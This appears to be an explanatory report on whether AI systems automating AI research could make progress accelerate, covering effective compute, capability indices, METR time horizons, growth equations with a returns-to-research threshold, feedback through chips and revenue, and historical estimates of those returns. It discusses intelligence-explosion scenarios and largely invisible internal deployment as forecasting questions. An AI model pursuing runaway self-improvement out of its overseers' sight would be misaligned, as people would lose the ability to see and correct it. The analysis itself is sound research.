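# Will AI that improves AI speed up progress and adoption, and why might the change look sudden?

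## What is being forecast, and in what units

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of building better AI systems, which includes writing code, preparing data, running experiments and deciding which experiments to fund. People once did nearly all of it. Models now write most of the code at the companies that develop AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of whom work at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do this work, creates a feedback loop because a better model can help produce its successor sooner. Forecasters disagree about whether that feedback will push progress beyond its already fast pace, how soon the gains will reach ordinary use, and how abrupt the change will look to people outside the industry. They disagree partly about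 facts and partly because they measure different things.

### Internal capability, public capability and use

The capability of the best model inside a company matters most for the feedback, because the company's researchers use that model to build the next one. Developers often use a model in-house before releasing it, or without releasing it at all, which is called internal deployment. Chan and colleagues warn that a great deal of automation could happen this way without outsiders seeing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got rare inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, according to the summary in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,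 saying it could speed up other developers.

Almost every published chart shows the capability of the best public model, not the best internal one. Anyone can test a public model, so the data are better, but public models trail the internal frontier by an interval that outsiders don't know. That interval can also change. If a company holds its models back for longer, the public line flattens even though internal work continues as before, and the eventual release shows up as a jump.

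A third quantity is use, meaning what people, firms and governments do with the models they can get. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its developer into use, and a high test score does not guarantee it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability ranking.

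### Linear, exponential and superexponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes the same time. It grows superexponentially when that percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, all three start at 1 and first double after one year. In the last column, each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before.

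| Level reached | Linear: years elapsed | Exponential: years elapsed | Superexponential: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 4.5 |

The exponential and superexponential columns differ by about ten weeks after two doublings, which noisy data would easily hide, and by more than five years after ten. The superexponential column never gets past year five, because its doublings keep getting shorter and infinitely many of them fit in before then. No real process doubles infinitely many times, so a superexponential curve can only describe a stretch of time that ends when something runs out.

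The term "intelligence explosion" has two definitions in use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematical one, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The second definition is more useful to a forecaster because growth can meet it and then stop.

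AI could double the pace of progress once, after which progress would continue at the new steady rate. That would not be superexponential growth, in which the rate keeps rising, but the two would look much the same on a chart for a while.

### What goes into AI progress

Progress in AI draws on human researchers, AI labour, data, and computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to produce the final model, experiment compute to test ideas (usually on smaller models), and inference compute to run finished models for customers or for their own research.

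AI labour depends on how good the models are and how many copies a company can afford to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

Better methods enter the account as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. By one simple yardstick that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about two and a half times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Multiplying the hardware by the methods gives a common unit:

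effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company triples its training compute and finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) that effective training compute had recently been doubling about every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year.

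The multiplication is an approximation. Matching GPT-2 is a narrow test, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and how the gains depend on scale. If some methods improve efficiency only in very large training runs, efficiency partly depends on training compute, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from research than the formula implies.

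AI can feed back on several of these inputs, and Forethought separates three loops: software, chip design, and the building of more chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Most of the argument about a rapid acceleration therefore concerns software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

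### Measuring capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. A model's capabilities are harder to measure, because the standard tests, or benchmarks, stop being useful as models improve. A benchmark that every model fails one year may be trivial the next, and at either extreme it cannot distinguish a good model from a better one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by stitching many benchmarks together. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and suppose that

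score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent and α sets how steeply the score climbs on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results at once, and two models that never sat the same test still end up on one scale. The original fit covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

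The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the running version, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so the zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary. Only differences between scores and changes in the slope over time are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out. The rate for models without reasoning training is 6 points a year.

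A model's overall score can hide differences between domains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reverses on software, with Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. The software score is probably more relevant to forecasting AI research automation. The index also underrates specialised models and overrates models that developers have tuned to its tests. Small leads mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a gap equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

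Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, built largely on tests that outsiders cannot see. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so a forecaster cannot subtract one from the other to find how far ahead the company's internal models are.

### Measuring capability: time horizon

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the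 human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent (or 80 per cent).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. It does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

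When Epoch launched the ECI, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth on the ECI therefore means exponential growth in time horizon, and 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same doubling time for METR's earlier chart. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both scales rely on tasks that a computer can grade.

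The trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon. A note that METR (2026) published in January, written by one of the method's main authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In the task set that METR (2026) released the same month, only 5 of 31 long tasks had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried such uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

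Equal multiples of time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. As models improved through this range, their horizons would grow quickly with little gain in ability. The horizon may also grow faster than ability at the top of the scale. In its January note, METR accepts the argument that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have an infinite horizon, so the measure must at some point grow superexponentially. Superexponential growth in the horizon would then be weak evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

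Time horizon mostly leaves out work that nobody can grade automatically. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's summary gives two results on judgement: METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

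*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal research tasks. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the inferred horizons are extrapolated from test scores and the company figures come from a different set of tasks. But it is credible that horizons on the companies' tasks are shorter than ECI scores imply, since METR has also found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

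Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that most economic work needs. Narrow gains might be enough to drive the feedback loop of AI improving AI inside a laboratory while having much less effect on the rest of the economy.

### From "unquestionably" to a condition

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process in works of 2001 and 2008. In 2017 the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived conditions for explosive growth through automation, and in 2023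 Tom Davidson built an early formal model of AI development around compute. Good's conclusion does not follow if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, or if some input that AI cannot supply runs short. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself only if a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

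### The order of the questions

Full automation of AI research and continued acceleration afterwards are separate claims. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson breaks the feedback into three links, any of which may be weak: more capability gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives more capability. If AI lets researchers work three times faster but they spend the time saved waiting for experiments, AI progress speeds up by less than three times.

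A careful forecaster would therefore take the questions in this order, since each answer leans on the ones before it:

1. Under what condition does the feedback make progress accelerate, instead of lifting it once to a higher steady rate?
2. When cumulative research effort doubles, how many times does algorithmic efficiency double?
3. Could a shortage of compute or data, tasks that AI cannot do, or slow experiments hold the feedback back?
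4. How much faster has progress already become, and how much of the gain is due to AI?
5. Where do those estimates lead over the next few years?
6. How long do people, firms and governments take to put a new capability to use?
7. Which kinds of research and decision-making speed up first?
8. How much of this can the public see as it happens, and would a gradual rise look like a sudden one?

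## Deriving the condition for faster-than-exponential progress

Automated research accelerates if the research labour that AI supplies grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation that accounts for both, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, E for the research labour that goes into improving it, and dA/dt for the speed at which A rises. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on compute and data for simplicity, and write

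dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1 they make less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

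growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With β at 1 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. To keep progress steady, labour has to grow fast enough for E^λ to keep up with A^β, and it does so when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. (In steady growth, current effort and cumulative effort double together, so either can serve as the measure.)

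### Full automation and its three regimes

Suppose that AI now does all the research. If A measures how efficiently models run, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If A measures how efficiently models train, the same chips produce a more capable model instead. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is also worth twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives

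dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β decides what happens next.

| r = λ/β | Growth rate as A rises | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls | Slower than exponential |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Exponential |
| Above 1 | Rises | Superexponential |

Some papers use r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values. Ord also points out that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which is not quite the same as an explosion in intelligence. The equation may understate what could happen, since automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

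### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. Since λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of the current pace of software progress. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about half a month.

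A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A contrasting case keeps β at 1.01 and lowers λ to 0.81, so r is 0.80. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. The table compares the two cases with steady growth and with a human workforce that never grows and gets no help from AI. In all four, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

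| Doublings completed | r = 1.39: months elapsed | r = 1: months elapsed | r = 0.80: months elapsed | Fixed human workforce: months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 32 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 30.3 | 143 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 31.5 | 49.6 | 592 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75.1 | 2,414 |

When r is 0.80, progress slows, and after nine doublings its pace is 29 per cent of what it was at the start. But the fixed human workforce would need about two centuries to complete the same nine doublings. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but automation can still be important.

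Over a year or two, the starting pace matters as much as r. Each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the first one takes, so halving the first doubling time halves the whole timetable. If the first doubling takes nine months, the rate implied by the GPT-2 yardstick, it would take almost three years to reach the tenfold pace.

Progress could also start much faster than today's pace, since a developer could run far more automated researchers than it now has human employees. If that made progress five times faster from the first day, the r = 0.80 case would complete nine doublings in 15 months, sooner than the r = 1.39 case without that speedup. Forecasts therefore need to account for the initial speedup as well as whether r exceeds 1.

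The example's λ of 1.40 is also unusual. It means that doubling the workforce multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas λ is 1 or below in Jones's model, which is based on the assumption that researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72, the difference between λ and β would shrink from 0.39 to 0.28, and reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. Forecasts that use the same r can therefore differ by half a year on timing.

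### Partial automation

Today people still do part of the work, so research labour does not rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by adding up elasticities. They ask how much faster efficiency improves, in per cent, when its level is 1 per cent higher and nothing from outside the loop has changed. The answer is the total elasticity, and it has two parts:

total elasticity = self-loop + capability loop

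The self-loop is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. In the capability loop, higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models speed up research. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of these two effects. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

Full automation is a special case. With Chan and colleagues' values the self-loop is −0.01 and the capability loop is 1.40, for a total of 1.39. Under partial automation, suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases total research effort by only s per cent. The capability loop becomes λ × s, and the condition for acceleration simplifies to

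r × s > 1

If r is 1.39, s has to exceed 0.72, so acceleration could sustain itself before AI has taken over every research task. If r is 0.80, s has to exceed 1.25, so each gain in efficiency would have to increase research effort more than proportionally. That is possible if greater capability is worth more than extra copies, for instance because no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one.

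Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with the available data. They set r at about 1, so a doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort to meet the condition. In Epoch AI's data, a doubling of effective compute corresponds to a rise of about 4.5 points on the ECI. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

The actual figure has probably been lower. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported working four times faster with Claude. Cunningham and colleagues compared that with a rise of 16 ECI points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. This implies a speedup of about 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

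The true average was probably below 9 per cent, because staff probably overestimated their own speed-up and labour is only one input to research. But an average hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The threshold is also uncertain. It drops from 15 per cent to about 11 per cent if r is 1.39 instead of 1. On these numbers, the software loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it was close enough that a better estimate of the speed-up or the threshold could change this conclusion.

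Progress that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce temporary growth spurts, which end unless AI starts to improve the other process.

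### Feedback through chips and revenue

So far we have assumed a fixed stock of chips. Letting it grow adds feedback loops that are slower than the software loop but can reinforce it.

Ord recounts an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the automated researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In practice, each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and capital than the last, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture no matter how quickly its designers think.

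Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain an acceleration on their own can sustain one together. Suppose that 1 per cent better software speeds up software progress by 0.7 per cent and chip progress by 0.4 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips speed up chip progress by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each progresses 1.1 per cent faster, and the pair accelerates.

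Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They put all the elasticities into a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. This result does not establish how fast automation will be.

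In another loop, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which lead to more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can run through the whole economy or through a single company's budget, and that the company version is plainly happening already. Part of the loop doesn't involve research, because a company can buy more training compute.

The full condition for faster-than-exponential progress is that the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. With the 9 per cent figure, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute the remaining 0.4 or so. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. If the gain in capability caused all of that growth, each point would bring about 8 per cent more revenue, and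 spending that extra revenue on training compute would contribute about 0.5. The total would then slightly exceed 1.

This estimate is generous, because revenue also grows as customers adopt existing models, and companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money. Even so, the calculation suggests that growth in compute could make progress faster than exponential when the software loop alone falls somewhat short. An acceleration that depended on compute would be slower, since companies have to turn the extra money into chips, data centres and power supplies before it can raise capability.

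### How delay changes the curve

The growth equation assumes that every gain in efficiency adds to the research workforce immediately. In practice, developers have to build the improvement into a model, and often train that model, before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and argues that forecasters have neglected it.

If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains become, though it can still grow superexponentially. Ord therefore separates two kinds of growth that the standard equation treats as one. The first reaches infinity at a definite date, while the second outpaces every exponential but always stays finite.

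Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds lasting a month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on would all fit into two months. Rounds lasting a month, half a month, a third of a month, a quarter of a month and so on shrink too slowly, and their total length has no limit. Progress also can't reach infinity in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length. A shrinking doubling time is not enough, because it can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length and each one achieves more.

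Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to Chan and colleagues' numbers. Without a delay, A reaches infinity after 19 months, but it never does if an improvement takes three months to affect research labour. With this delay, once the process is well under way, the number of doublings completed doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still extremely fast.

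Delay also matters long before the equation reaches infinity. In the 17-month example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, which is about how long it takes to train a leading model. If research labour instead rises only once every three months, when a new model takes over, and the other numbers stay the same, calculating the equation round by round shows that progress reaches the tenfold pace after about three years. By then efficiency would have risen by a factor of millions, compared with about 370 in the original example. r would have to stay at 1.39 across that much wider range, so the three-month delay makes a tenfold acceleration less likely as well as later.

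It is unclear how much of this delay developers can avoid. They can train an existing model further instead of starting again, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that efficiency gains could progressively shorten training runs. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner cannot also use it to train a stronger model.

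Some loops are much shorter. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. It would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, the rounds would get shorter and growth would become superexponential. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential, and later level off as AI approached some limit. In that case, superexponential growth would be a transition between two steady rates, and the important unknown would be how much faster the second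 is.

### The objection that nothing reaches infinity

When r is above 1, the standard equation takes A to infinity at a definite date. No real quantity of this kind can do that, so a sceptic may conclude that the equation is wrong and its forecasts worthless. Chan and colleagues agree that A cannot become infinite. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed, so r must eventually fall below 1.

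The conclusion does not follow, because exponential growth cannot continue forever either, yet it describes the early spread of many things that later level off. The equation is usable for a forecast as long as it still holds over the range the forecast covers.

The tenfold pace in the 17-month example requires efficiency to rise about 370-fold. That is less than the 700-fold gain of the past seven years, as measured by GPT-2, but nobody knows whether that much improvement is still possible on a fixed stock of chips.

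Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested models like this equation against growth of a few per cent a year. In the example, A doubles within months and eventually within weeks, so the early part is more credible than the end. After four doublings, which take just over a year, the pace has tripled and efficiency has risen only 16-fold.

The exact date at which A would reach infinity deserves almost no weight, because it depends on the assumption that progress follows a fixed power of A at every level. Ord shows that a slightly different equation, with dA/dt proportional to A × log A, gives superexponential growth with no such date. The two equations can give similar results over any period that researchers could measure. For example, monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would clearly be accelerating, but that pattern could continue without A ever reaching infinity.

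When Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times, the threshold stayed at r = 1, but the date became even less certain. If each improvement doubles A, the middle 90 per cent of outcomes ranges from about 10 to 32 months.

A more limited claim survives the objection: if r is above 1 under full automation, and delays and shortages do not interfere, progress will speed up for as long as those conditions last. Rapid change does not require superexponential growth, however. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

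## Estimating the returns to AI research

No company has yet handed all of its AI research over to AI, so nobody has observed r under full automation. Forecasters estimate it from the years when people did the research. Efficiency improved at a roughly steady rate in those years while research effort kept growing, and under steady growth r is simply the ratio of the two growth rates:

r = doublings of efficiency per year ÷ doublings of research effort per year

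If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Forecasting with that number means assuming that ideas will get harder to find for AI researchers at the same rate as they did for human researchers.

### Estimates from papers and from OpenAI's budget

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They measured progress using existing estimates of how fast efficiency had risen in each subfield, and effort by counting the papers published each year that were listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They then looked for the values of λ and β that best fitted both, starting from deliberately vague assumptions.

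All three central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90 per cent credible interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by what OpenAI put into research between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. To combine the two growth rates, they assumed a company spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes to progress. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. After some adjustments, they gave compute a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third.

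On this measure, effort doubled about 1.66 times a year. Efficiency tripled each year, which is 1.59 doublings, so r is about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort halves the estimate for language models and moves it below the threshold.

Researchers have better data on chess programs' progress, because they can track playing strength year by year instead of relying on one average growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 1.12. This is one of the lowest estimates, and it comes from the cleanest data, which is a reason for caution even though chess programs have little in common with language models.

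### The rate of algorithmic progress

Estimates of efficiency growth, the numerator of the ratio, vary widely. Anson Ho surveyed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). For pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the estimates' combined error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Some researchers pick a level of capability and track how much less compute later models need to reach it. Few models reach any given level, so the estimate can depend on a handful of data points, and the method has occasionally produced absurd estimates, as high as a 30,000-fold reduction a year. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. One of Ho's own papers did this and assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Relaxing that assumption might cut the estimated growth rate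 to as little as a ninth of the original figure.

The table shows how much this matters by comparing six estimates of efficiency growth with the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which Tadepalli puts at 2.36-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, counting only changes that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
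| Training image-recognition models, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open-weight models at a fixed test score, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency, as used in the 17-month example | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |
| All stages of training (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Ho's 80 per cent interval for the last row runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which would put r between 0.8 and 4.6. Ho still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is credible, because different methods agree on it and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

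### Which way the errors point

Compute grew alongside research effort, which probably makes the estimates of r too high. The training compute of notable models rose about fourfold a year, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the improvements responsible.

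In one study, researchers took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements studied cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, an older design. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining the gains published for individual improvements exaggerates progress.

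Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformers needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. When they extended these trends to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years.

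If that is right, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models that made fuller use of two discoveries, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But the 88 per cent figure is uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, it relies on extending a trend to models that used about 100,000 times more compute than the largest experiments. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure because it appears in the experiments themselves.

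Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for the feedback loop. Suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 achieves nothing until the company gets more compute. Automated researchers could then find a long series of better methods that nobody could put to use.

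They also offer a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do. We can't settle this from the field's history, because leading companies have never had to work for long without more compute. One reason for doubt, given in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), is that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

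Compute also makes research effort harder to measure. Researchers had more compute for experiments every year, but in a software-only feedback loop only labour grows. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as OpenAI's budget suggests, then doubling labour adds only a third of a doubling in effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut their estimates by a factor of three, to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision. The size of this cut depends on how easily extra labour can make up for a bottleneck in experiments, which the historical ratio doesn't measure.

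Other errors probably make r too low. Counting papers or their authors is a poor way to measure labour because it can miss relevant work done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of passing information between layers that came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic research. Leaving out this work affects r only if it grew at a different rate from the work counted. Ho and Whitfill think it grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

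The correction could be large, because r depends heavily on whose work is counted. Tadepalli cites growth of 23 per cent a year in research and engineering staff across the sector. If efficiency tripled each year, using that figure instead of the staff growth at leading companies would raise r from 1.3 to 5.3. That is certainly too high, since much of the wider sector's work has no bearing on language models.

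Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. If overall efficiency has been rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about twice as high. But some of that gain comes from better data, which companies pay for. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. If spending on data grew faster than the inputs researchers count, the estimates understate how fast effort grew, and the correction to r should be smaller.

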